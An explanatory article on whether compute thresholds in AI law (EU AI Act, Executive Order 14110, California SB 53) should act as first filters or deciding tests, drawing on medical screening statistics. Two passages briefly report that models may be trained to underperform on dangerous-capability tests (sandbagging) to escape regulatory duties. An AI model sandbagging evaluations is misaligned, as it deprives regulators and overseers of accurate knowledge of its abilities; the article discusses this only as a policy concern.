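# Compute thresholds in AI law: first filter or deciding test?

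## What are the two ways a law can use a compute threshold?

A compute threshold is a figure in a law or proposed law for the amount of computation used to train an AI model. The developer of a model that exceeds it may have to notify a government, submit to a review, or take on safety duties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets the figure at 10^25 operations. In the United States the usual figure is 10^26, which first appeared in Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in 2023 and later revoked by President Trump. By 2025 it had become a standard for extra scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). California's law on the most powerful models also uses it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have enacted laws on such models too.

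A law can use a compute threshold as a first filter, to select models for an examination that determines what the developer has to do. Or it can use the threshold as the deciding test, which determines the developer's obligations without an examination. People who argue about whether compute thresholds are a good idea often have different uses in mind.

### One model, two legal positions

Take a language model with 400 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), whose developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words into which developers cut text). A common approximation for its training compute is

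C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. That gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the EU's figure and a little over a third of the American one. A developer who offers this model in Europe must notify the European Commission, and takes on the duties for models "with systemic risk" unless it can persuade the Commission that the model is an exception. In California the same model is not a "frontier model" at all. It is the same file of numbers in both places.

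A model below the American threshold can also be a major one. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed no more than 10^26 operations, counting post-training. The thread is about *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published company data.

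### What the number counts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that AI chips mostly use. This total is easy to confuse with speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; operations per second would be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Executive Order 14110 set limits for both total operations and speed. The speed limit, 10^20 operations per second, applied to computing clusters, regardless of what anyone trained on them.

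The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token during training. Processing the token takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the formula only for some large "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many current models use only part of the network for each token, so using their full parameter count would overestimate the compute. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the EU's Joint Research Centre published, also lists complex architectures among the difficulties of estimating compute.

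A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. In one example, the Commission assumes Nvidia H100 chips that have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and reach 50% of it. On those assumptions, 10,000 chips would need about 84 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model.

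The guidelines allow either method, as long as the developer believes its estimate is accurate within 30%. For the model above, the true figure would then be between 2.5 and 4.7 × 10^25, well away from both thresholds. The margin matters more near a threshold. If a developer honestly estimates 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold.

Laws also differ on which computation counts toward the threshold. Under the EU's rules, a developer counts fine-tuning (further training that specialises a model) and the computation used to generate non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model from whose outputs the new one learns. California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications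 to the original training run. Executive Order 14110 had no provision on fine-tuning, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out, so it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the compute count. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns the main training run ("pre-training"), that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of, and that counting it would mean developers had to measure again after every round. Those percentages date from 2024, and reinforcement learning has become a much bigger part of training since. Including later training can change whether a model is covered. For example, a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 1.2 × 10^25 of later training would exceed the threshold under California's way of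 counting, but not if only pre-training counted.

All of this concerns training. Using a model, which engineers call inference, also takes computation, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing threshold regime that bases a duty on that computation.

### Why lawmakers chose a quantity they can know in advance

Legislators would like to regulate danger, or at least capability, but nobody can fully test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before release. Developers can estimate computation in advance because they reserve the chips and plan the run months ahead. The Commission therefore expects a developer to estimate the total before pre-training starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission; otherwise, it has to keep tracking the total in case the model crosses the threshold later.

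Knowing the amount of computation in advance is useful to lawmakers because it helps predict how the finished model will perform. Empirical regularities called scaling laws show that a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve as developers use more computation, data and parameters. Abilities in real tasks improve too, though *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* concedes that they do so less predictably. Because computation costs money, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms without a written exemption.

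A practical weakness is that regulators mostly rely on the compute figure the developer reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that none has an independent technical way to check whether the reported compute is accurate or whether developers have disclosed every relevant run.

### The trigger and the consequence

Every threshold provision has a trigger, which is what somebody measures and the level at which it matters, and a consequence, which is what follows for the developer. Most public argument is about the trigger, such as whether 10^25 is too low or whether fine-tuning should count. The consequence gets less attention, although it varies more.

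Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 53 set nearly identical triggers at 10^26 operations, but for different purposes. The order used the threshold to get information for officials. A company whose model exceeded it had to tell the government about its training plans, describe how it protected the model, and hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. SB 53 uses the threshold to set a model's regulatory status, the legal category that determines which duties apply. A general-purpose model that exceeds it is a "frontier model".

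A threshold works as a filter when it only selects models for notification or review, and a later evaluation or risk assessment, called the second-stage review, settles their status. It works as a determinant when crossing it settles a model's status without further judgement. Heim and Koessler want compute to be an "initial filter" and oppose letting it alone decide which safety measures a developer must ultimately adopt. Others would avoid using compute at all because they consider it a poor measure of risk, or would use it only alongside better indicators. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) surveys these positions and finds no consensus.

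### Five uses, from a notice to a verdict

Real laws and proposals fall on a range between these two uses, depending on how much remains to be decided once a model crosses the threshold.

The lightest use of a compute threshold is to trigger a duty to notify. The developer must tell the authorities that the model exists or soon will, and the law may require nothing more. Executive Order 14110 came close to this, since it mostly required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to provide information.

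A flag followed by review goes one step further, because the notice triggers an examination that decides the status. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests, for example, that a threshold could flag a training run for an audit or a risk assessment before the run begins.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the law treats a model that crosses the threshold as regulated unless the developer proves otherwise, as with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A flag has the opposite default, so a flagged model stays outside the regulated category if reviewers never get to it.

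The EU also uses a threshold that is somewhere between a flag and a presumption. The Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video, as an indication that a model is "general-purpose". A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, but a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts if it handles a wide range of tasks well.

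A combined test, or hybrid trigger, uses compute and a second measurement, usually of money. California's category with heavier duties, the "large frontier developer", requires a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million. Both criteria are numerical, so no official has to exercise judgment.

A law can also let the compute threshold alone decide a model's legal status. The most extreme examples are proposed international treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes their "strict" thresholds, above which training is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the proposals it compares give figures, with strict thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. The 400-billion-parameter model would be illegal under two of the four, while the other two would let its developer proceed under licence or supervision.

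Notification and flagging are filters, while a combined test and a bare number are determinants. The presumption is harder to classify because it works as a determinant when a developer raises no objection, but more like a filter when the developer objects with good evidence.

### Legal wording and the weight of the duties

Lawmakers can decide how conclusive a threshold is separately from how much it then requires, and can combine the two choices as they like. The range above is therefore not a scale of severity, and a conclusive number is not necessarily harsher than a notice.

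Whether a threshold is conclusive doesn't determine how heavy the resulting duties are. A law could require every developer above 10^26 to fill in a one-page registration form, with no exceptions and no appeal. Developers can contest the EU's presumption, but it carries substantial duties. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, even while the Commission considers an objection. Most developers would surely prefer the registration form, despite having no appeal. The EU's softer 10^23 indication leads to intermediate duties, mainly technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

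Even a pure filter is, in a small way, a deciding test. If every developer above the threshold must notify, that duty depends on compute alone, and any argument that the model is harmless is considered later, if at all. Calling a threshold a "filter" is therefore informative only once it is clear which duties wait for the review and which do not.

### Two kinds of error

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) states that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws a sharp boundary. A threshold will therefore misclassify some models. A false positive is a model that the law regulates even though it does not pose the targeted risk, and a false negative is a model that the law leaves out even though it poses that risk.

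Those terms apply to single models, and lawyers have matching terms for rules. An over-inclusive rule covers cases outside its purpose, and an under-inclusive rule misses cases within it. Heim and Koessler note that a low threshold risks being over-inclusive and a high one risks being under-inclusive. A rule can easily be both. If the Commission applied its 10^23 figure with no exceptions, the rule would cover the speech transcriber and still miss an unusually versatile small model.

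Whether a threshold has misclassified a model depends on the risk that the law targets, and the EU and California target different risks. The EU's "systemic risk" is tied to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it includes harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. California's "catastrophic risk" means a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The 400-billion-parameter model is above the EU's threshold and below California's. If it poses a systemic risk but not a catastrophic one, both thresholds have classified it correctly. If it lags well behind the best models by the time of its release and poses no systemic risk, it is a false positive under the EU's law unless the developer wins an exemption. If it can give expert-level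 help with a biological weapon, it is a false negative under California's law.

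## Why do many researchers say compute should only be a first filter?

A threshold that misclassifies some models can still be useful if somebody reviews the flagged ones before the expensive duties begin. This position took shape in three works from 2024. Heim and Koessler made the general case. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter of the Institute for Law and AI, set it out in legal terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, discussed compute alongside two other kinds of threshold. Heim and Koessler each worked on two of the three, so the works are closer to one argument than to three independent endorsements.

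### What makes compute a usable filter

A first filter has to be easy to apply, because the regulator applies it to every developer. Developers can calculate training compute in advance with little effort, whereas data quality has many dimensions and no agreed unit, and capability benchmarks go out of date. Outsiders could also check a compute figure without learning trade secrets, since cloud companies already count chip-hours to bill customers who rent their chips, though such checks are not yet common practice.

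Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade. A developer who uses the same methods with less compute gets a weaker model, which presumably carries less risk, so evading the threshold this way partly achieves what the law intends. With a benchmark, by contrast, a developer may be able to lower the score without removing the dangerous ability. But the argument assumes that methods stay the same, and when they improve, a developer can get the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress rather than circumvention. That is fair to the developer, but the regulator may still never hear of the model.

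Finally, a high threshold reaches few companies because training above it is expensive. At a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which Heim and Koessler call optimistic, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, before salaries and experiments. This advantage shrinks over time, since they estimate that computation per dollar doubles about every two years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) accepts the filter argument. However, its median projection is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26, so a review process built for a handful of models would have to handle dozens.

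### Why compute is a poor measure of risk

Compute is linked to risk indirectly. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, which tend to bring greater risk.

Performance on specific tasks doesn't always improve smoothly with compute. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and on others an ability appears abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero in arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. But an all-or-nothing result is often what matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

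How much risk a model's capabilities create depends largely on things outside the model. Heim and Koessler name the number and skill of people who want to misuse it, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures. A model could therefore become more or less dangerous even if nobody changes it.

Each link in this chain adds error, so three fairly strong correlations can combine into a weak one. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, all three were linear, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for roughly a quarter of the variation in risk. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

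Some dangerous models need very little compute. Researchers took MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, and had it search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents. Heim and Koessler accept that low-compute models can be dangerous and leave part of that problem to other laws. Their argument is about general-purpose models, for which there is better evidence that capabilities increase with compute.

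### From a crude measure to a light duty

Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the cheaper and less final the duties that a law attaches to it should be. Compute is a crude measure, so crossing the threshold should require a developer to notify the regulator, evaluate the model and assess its risks. The results should then decide which mitigation measures the developer must take, such as tighter security or limits on access.

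The argument rests on both empirical claims and judgements about regulatory design. The empirical claims, which new evidence could overturn, are that compute correlates with capability, that it is inexpensive to measure, and that evaluations track risk more closely. The judgements are that heavy duties should depend on the better measure and that small firms should be spared the burden. Someone could accept all the empirical claims and still prefer a fixed compute threshold, because it is faster to apply or because developers can plan around it.

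Heim and Koessler point to similar filters elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and investigates further only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. The second example fits less well, because the duty to assess depends on the user count alone.

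Researchers who favor compute as a first filter also allow exceptions. They say a law may require some precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, because someone could steal the model before it has been tested. The developer should be able to drop those precautions later if they prove unnecessary. A law may also rely more heavily on a threshold so high that it affects only a few rich companies, and their example is a duty on large compute providers to check who their customers are. They also think most AI law should ignore compute altogether, because biased hiring systems and privacy breaches harm people regardless of how much compute was used in training.

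With those exceptions, Heim and Koessler find both Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act mostly consistent with their advice. The order fits easily because it mainly collected information. The AI Act also requires developers of models above 10^25 FLOP to reduce systemic risks. Heim and Koessler reconcile this with their advice by proposing that the codes of practice, the detailed guidance under the Act, vary the measures according to evaluation results. They also welcome the developer's right to show that its model poses no systemic risk. Their idea of a filter therefore allows a law to presume that a model above the threshold is risky, as long as the developer has a real chance to rebut that.

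### The legal version

Pistillo and his co-authors call a compute threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and want every threshold to come with a way to update it. In the United States, for instance, Congress could let an agency change the threshold first and take public comments afterwards.

They also describe what goes wrong when a law skips compute and depends on capability tests alone. A developer can't know its legal position until it has built the model and spent the money. There is no standard set of tests, so the choice of evaluator could decide whether the law applies. Outsiders who want to check a result need far more access than developers like to give. A developer can also train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous abilities. And it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one.

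*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also describes how compute could serve as legal evidence without a threshold. In a negligence case, a court might treat a very large training run as one sign that the developer should have foreseen serious harm, and weigh it alongside the model's safeguards and setting.

### Three thresholds with different jobs

Koessler and colleagues give compute the smallest role in a scheme that also uses capability and risk thresholds. Under a capability threshold, a developer needs further safety measures once its model can do a specified thing, such as give useful help with a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with such thresholds by 2024. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should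 occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

| Threshold | What somebody measures | Main weakness | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Far removed from actual harm | Choosing models for closer examination, oversight and some early precautions, such as security |
| Capability | What the model can do | Harder to test, and still only a stand-in for risk | Main trigger for further safety measures, including fast ones such as a pause |
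| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Estimates are still unreliable | Ideally, deciding when more safety measures are necessary; for now, informing decisions and helping to set capability thresholds |

Koessler and colleagues reject compute as a test of whether a risky activity may go ahead. They don't let risk estimates decide this either, because nobody can yet produce reliable ones. They give capability thresholds the main role partly because they have ruled out these two alternatives.

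The general idea of separate jobs has support beyond this group. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports on 166 experts who rated 98 statements about thresholds. The experts generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but they were divided on what compute thresholds should do.

### The case against compute even as a filter

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who in 2024 headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for regulators to pick out the right models with any fixed number.

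Her main evidence is that small models have improved. On a public leaderboard for open models, the average daily best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Better data and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, explain part of this. Other gains come from computation that a training total leaves out because it happens after training, when a model reasons at length, consults documents or picks the best of several attempts.

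Hooker also doubts that anyone can say where a threshold should be set. She points to the sudden jumps in ability, and to scaling laws that researchers often fit to fewer than a hundred models. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. The one specialised threshold was Executive Order 14110's limit of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without appearing much riskier than earlier models, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

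The leaderboard comparisons show that a model's size alone is a bad guide to its capability, but not that the most capable models of the day came from small training runs. They measure size in parameters, while a threshold is set in operations, which also depend on the amount of training data. By the usual approximation, an 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute to train as a 180-billion-parameter one if it is trained on 22.5 times as many tokens. None of the models compared was among the few that Heim and Koessler listed as above 10^25 operations in July 2024.

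She also notes that two models with equal compute can differ greatly in danger if only one has had safety training, but reviewers would discover that difference at the second stage. Her objections about small models and about computation after training do count against the filter itself, because a dangerous model that never reaches the threshold is not reviewed at all, however good the review process is.

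Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based largely on Hooker's essay, puts more weight on context. It compares compute to wattage, which is a poor guide to danger unless one knows whether the current feeds a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. A model that summarises patients' notes can do harm that a similar model searching a historical archive can't. The paper also warns that thresholds could draw safety staff away from present problems such as bias and misinformation. Its conclusion is milder than its argument, granting that thresholds are not "entirely without merit" and suggesting other criteria to complement them.

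Cohere has a commercial interest because it sells language models to businesses, as another critique, Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, mentions. Two of the smaller models that win in the comparisons, Command R and Aya 23, are Cohere's own, and the paper raises concerns about burdens on multilingual models, which Cohere builds. It is less clear whether Cohere would benefit from compute thresholds, since a threshold of 10^25 leaves small models alone, whereas a test based on performance might cover them. Hooker's view also doesn't seem to depend on her employer. She was already the former head of Cohere's laboratory when her later essay "On the slow death of scaling" appeared, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism*, and Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports that the essay makes the same comparisons.

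### Hooker's alternative is also a filter

Hooker would keep thresholds but have regulators rank each year's models on an index of several measures, perhaps including compute, and audit the top 5 to 10%. The cutoff would move automatically as models improved. Regulators would have a predictable workload each year, which would help new safety institutes build expertise, and they would examine models already in use as well as hypothetical future ones.

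A percentile cutoff still selects models for scrutiny by a number. The dispute is about which number to use, and both choices have drawbacks. Models can't be ranked until somebody has scored all of them, and performance scores exist only after training. A percentile also fixes how many models get an audit, regardless of how many deserve one. With 1,000 models and a 5% cut, regulators would audit 50 whether none or 150 were dangerous.

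*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, argues that without a compute threshold, every new model would need dangerous-capability tests, which large companies can afford and startups often can't. The article, published in the month after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned such thresholds, defends them only for "anticipated" risks, meaning dangers from abilities that no current model has. It argues that those abilities will probably appear first in the models with the most compute, so regulators should set the line just above existing models, test whatever crosses it, and raise it if the tests find nothing. Restrictions would depend only on the test results.

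That is a good answer to anyone who wants full evaluations for every model, but only a partial answer to Hooker, whose index could use cheap general benchmarks to choose the models for expensive audits. Transformer also concedes that OpenAI's o1, which gains ability by reasoning at length, may signal a move away from training compute. One of its remedies is to cover models with capabilities similar to those above the compute threshold, which it admits is "a bit of a fudge". That understates the problem, because someone would have to test models below the threshold to find the similar ones.

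### What has happened to the argument since 2024

After vetoing SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice in September 2024. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. It advises legislators to decide what a policy is for before choosing a threshold, and to allow for replacing both the figure and the measure itself over time. The duties it links to thresholds are disclosure, third-party assessment and adverse event reporting, which all produce information. However, the report doesn't say that compute should be used only as a first filter.

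Pistillo and LawAI, the institute behind the legal version, have since restated their position, with more emphasis on thresholds becoming outdated. Pistillo's 2025 paper with Villalobos, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describes compute as a simple but imprecise way to pre-select models that might be dangerous. LawAI says in a later commentary that compute combined with other measures is preferable to thresholds based on the developer. It adds that any threshold will inevitably become obsolete, so legislators should plan for quick and regular updates from the start. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, treats compute thresholds as "at best" an initial filter.

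Others have moved closer to Hooker's view. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that recent events have undermined the assumption behind most AI regulation, that ever larger pretraining runs are the main source of new capabilities. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the threshold might match one above it if its user spends enough computation on each answer. This effect has limits, since a model as capable as GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation. A law could count the computation spent on answers too, but then a model's status would depend on how somebody uses it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls improving algorithms the most widely discussed structural threat to governance based on compute, citing Hooker.

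Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually over a long period, but that forecast now looks doubtful. By 2026, some Claude models had advanced the frontier with no more than 10^26 operations, according to company data that Anthropic's Kaplan published. A fixed threshold works as a filter only if the link at least roughly holds, so this change matters more to their case than the filter's crudeness, which they had already conceded.

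### Does "imperfect proxy" imply "filter only"?

The crudeness of compute as a measure doesn't by itself show that it should only be a first filter. Blood alcohol is an imperfect proxy for dangerous driving, yet many countries convict drivers for exceeding a fixed limit. Hooker herself counts such limits among the successful uses of fixed thresholds, because the quantities behind them are stable. The case for using compute only as a filter also requires a second stage that judges the flagged models better than compute does, at an acceptable cost and soon enough to be useful.

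Heim and Koessler rate possible measures on several features, and their ratings can help check this. They call the ranking a first pass, and it is based on their own judgement, not on experiments.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
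| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

On these ratings, evaluations are only half a step better than compute on correlation with risk, and they are much easier to game. Gaming matters most when evaluations determine a developer's duties, which is how the filter argument would use them. If a good result means lighter duties, developers have a reason to choose convenient tests, and a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The correlation found in research may not hold once evaluations become a legal test.

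Capability tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If testers get a model to give working instructions for a weapon, they have learned something they could not have learned from a compute figure, and a regulator has good grounds for adding duties. If they fail, the model may be harmless, or they may have prompted it badly. The case for a second stage is therefore stronger when it adds duties than when it removes them.

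Heim and Koessler's exception for precautions fits this asymmetry rather well. A developer above the threshold starts with some protective duties and loses them only on good evidence. But this makes the threshold more than a filter, because it determines the developer's duties until someone produces that evidence. If the evidence is hard to produce, the threshold may determine them permanently.

Where nobody can yet carry out a competent second-stage review, lawmakers can allow for the crudeness of compute by keeping duties light or by setting the threshold high enough to affect only a few rich companies. That crudeness doesn't justify postponing every protective duty until such a review is possible.

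## How does two-stage screening work, and which errors can it not repair?

Doctors have long used the kind of two-stage screening that Heim and Koessler recommend for AI. They give many people a cheap test, give those who test positive an expensive one, and treat only the patients who test positive on both. Medical statisticians have worked out how errors accumulate across such a sequence of tests, and most of their results apply to AI models once the medical terms are replaced.

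### From the first estimate to the re-check

Screening starts with the developer, who estimates the compute before training and notifies the regulator if the estimate is above the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the developer arrived at it. At this point the regulator knows the size of the run and perhaps little else.

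The second-stage review begins once there is a model to test, and the test results determine which duties apply. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to test the model at its strongest, with fine-tuning and other enhancements, because users will get the enhanced version. They cite estimates that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would.

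Models change after their first review, so they need to be checked again. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model, and expects risk assessment to continue for as long as the model is in use. Heim and Koessler propose repeating the evaluations periodically and whenever changes amount to a new family of models, but not for every minor variant.

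In the EU the duties come before any review. The calculations below are for a pure filter, where they wait for it.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless models that it does not flag. A test that flags every model has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. Raising a cut-off generally lowers sensitivity and raises specificity (Smits 2010, *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*).

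Suppose a law imposes duties only on models that exceed the compute threshold and that the review then finds dangerous. A dangerous model has to be picked out twice, so

overall sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂

where Se₁ is the threshold's sensitivity and Se₂ is the review's sensitivity among the dangerous models that the threshold has flagged. If the threshold flags 90% of dangerous models and the review recognises 90% of those, the law catches 81%. Neither factor can be greater than 1, so the two stages together can never catch a larger share than the threshold flags.

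For harmless models it is the errors that multiply. A harmless model ends up with duties only if both stages get it wrong, which gives

overall specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

where Sp₁ and Sp₂ are the specificities of the threshold and the review. Gass (2020), in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, works through a medical case. The first test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%, and the second has 80% and 99%. Together they have a sensitivity of only 76%, which is worse than either test alone, and a specificity of 99.85%, which is better than either.

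Gass warns that these formulas assume the two tests make their mistakes independently. The product for sensitivity holds even without independence if Se₂ describes flagged models, and the same goes for specificity. The formulas can mislead when the second test's figures come from a different group of models. Harmless models above a compute threshold are mostly large and capable, so they probably resemble dangerous models more than a small chatbot does. An evaluation that clears 95% of all harmless models might clear noticeably fewer of those above the threshold.

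### A worked example

In this invented example, developers release 400 new models in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. A low compute threshold flags 60 models, including 9 of the 10. A high threshold flags 15, including 5 of the 10. If the flagged models are then reviewed, the review correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous ones and clears 95% of the rest.

| Threshold and its use | Reviews | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models burdened |
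|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, as determinant | 0 | 9 | 1 | 51 |
| Low, as filter | 60 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| High, as determinant | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| High, as filter | 15 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The fractions are averages over many such years. With the low threshold, the review applies the heavier duties to 90% of the 9 dangerous models flagged, or 8.1, and wrongly applies them to 5% of the 51 harmless ones, or about 2.6. The 1.9 missed models are the one that the threshold never flagged and the 0.9 that the review cleared by mistake.

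The review raises the share of dangerous models among those under heavy duties from 15% to about three quarters. Even a considerably worse review, with a specificity of 80% among flagged models, would reduce the number of harmless models under heavy duties from 51 to about 10.

The review can only remove models from the regulated group. It can't add dangerous models that the threshold failed to flag, and it wrongly releases some that would have been regulated if the threshold alone had decided. With the high threshold, 5 of the 5.5 misses happen before the review begins, so even a perfect review would leave 5. The low threshold with the imperfect review leaves fewer than 2.

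### The same errors in medicine

A second screening stage can reduce sensitivity, as a two-step blood test for cancer shows. *A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection in High-Risk Populations* reports results for a second test given only to people who were positive on the first. Specificity rose from 91.0% to 99.3%, so the share of healthy people with a false alarm fell from 9.0% to 0.7%. Sensitivity fell from 49.9% to 39.9%, because the second test rejected about one in five of the cancers that the first had found. The second test could not find the half that the first had missed, because those people were not tested again.

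Two-stage screening misses cases when the first stage tests for the wrong thing, as can happen when newborns are screened for cytomegalovirus, an infection that can cause deafness. Some programmes test for the virus only in babies who fail a hearing test. Many infected babies hear normally at birth, so these programmes would miss them however accurate the virus test was. Schleiss, Panther and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Overall Sensitivity and Specificity across Different Newborn Screening Algorithms*, calculate that in 100,000 births with 500 infected babies, such programmes would find between 111 and 145 of the infected babies, while testing every baby with saliva and urine samples would find 491. The 90% sensitivity they give for that method implies about 450, not 491, but the gap is large either way.

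A programme's reported sensitivity can leave out cases that its first test cannot detect. Schleiss and colleagues put the overall sensitivity of one hearing-first programme at 79%, although in the same calculation it finds only 118 of the 500 infected babies, or 24%. They multiplied the sensitivities of the individual tests, which leaves out infected babies who have no hearing loss. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by announcing that its reviews identify 90% of dangerous models when it has counted only the flagged ones.

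A regulator that reviews only flagged models can't work out its miss rate from its own records. Bowel cancer researchers had this problem for years, because most of their studies examined only the people whose first test was positive. To find out how many models it misses, an AI regulator would have to test some below the threshold or wait for missed models to cause accidents.

Waiting for problems to appear is a bad way to find the cases a first test missed. *Risk factors and clinical consequences of interval cancers* reports that almost half of the patients diagnosed with bowel cancer within two years of taking part in a screening programme had received a negative result. They were diagnosed after symptoms developed, a median of 13 months after the test, when more of the cancers were at a later stage. The study suggests that the negative result may have reassured some of them into seeking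 help late. Problems with an unflagged AI model could also be caught late if people took "below the threshold" to mean "safe".

### Why a filter should usually sit lower than a determinant

In the worked example, a false alarm leads to one review if the threshold is a filter, but to a full set of needless duties if it is the deciding test. Smits makes the same point about health care. A screening test should have high sensitivity if a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, but a test that leads directly to an invasive procedure needs high specificity.

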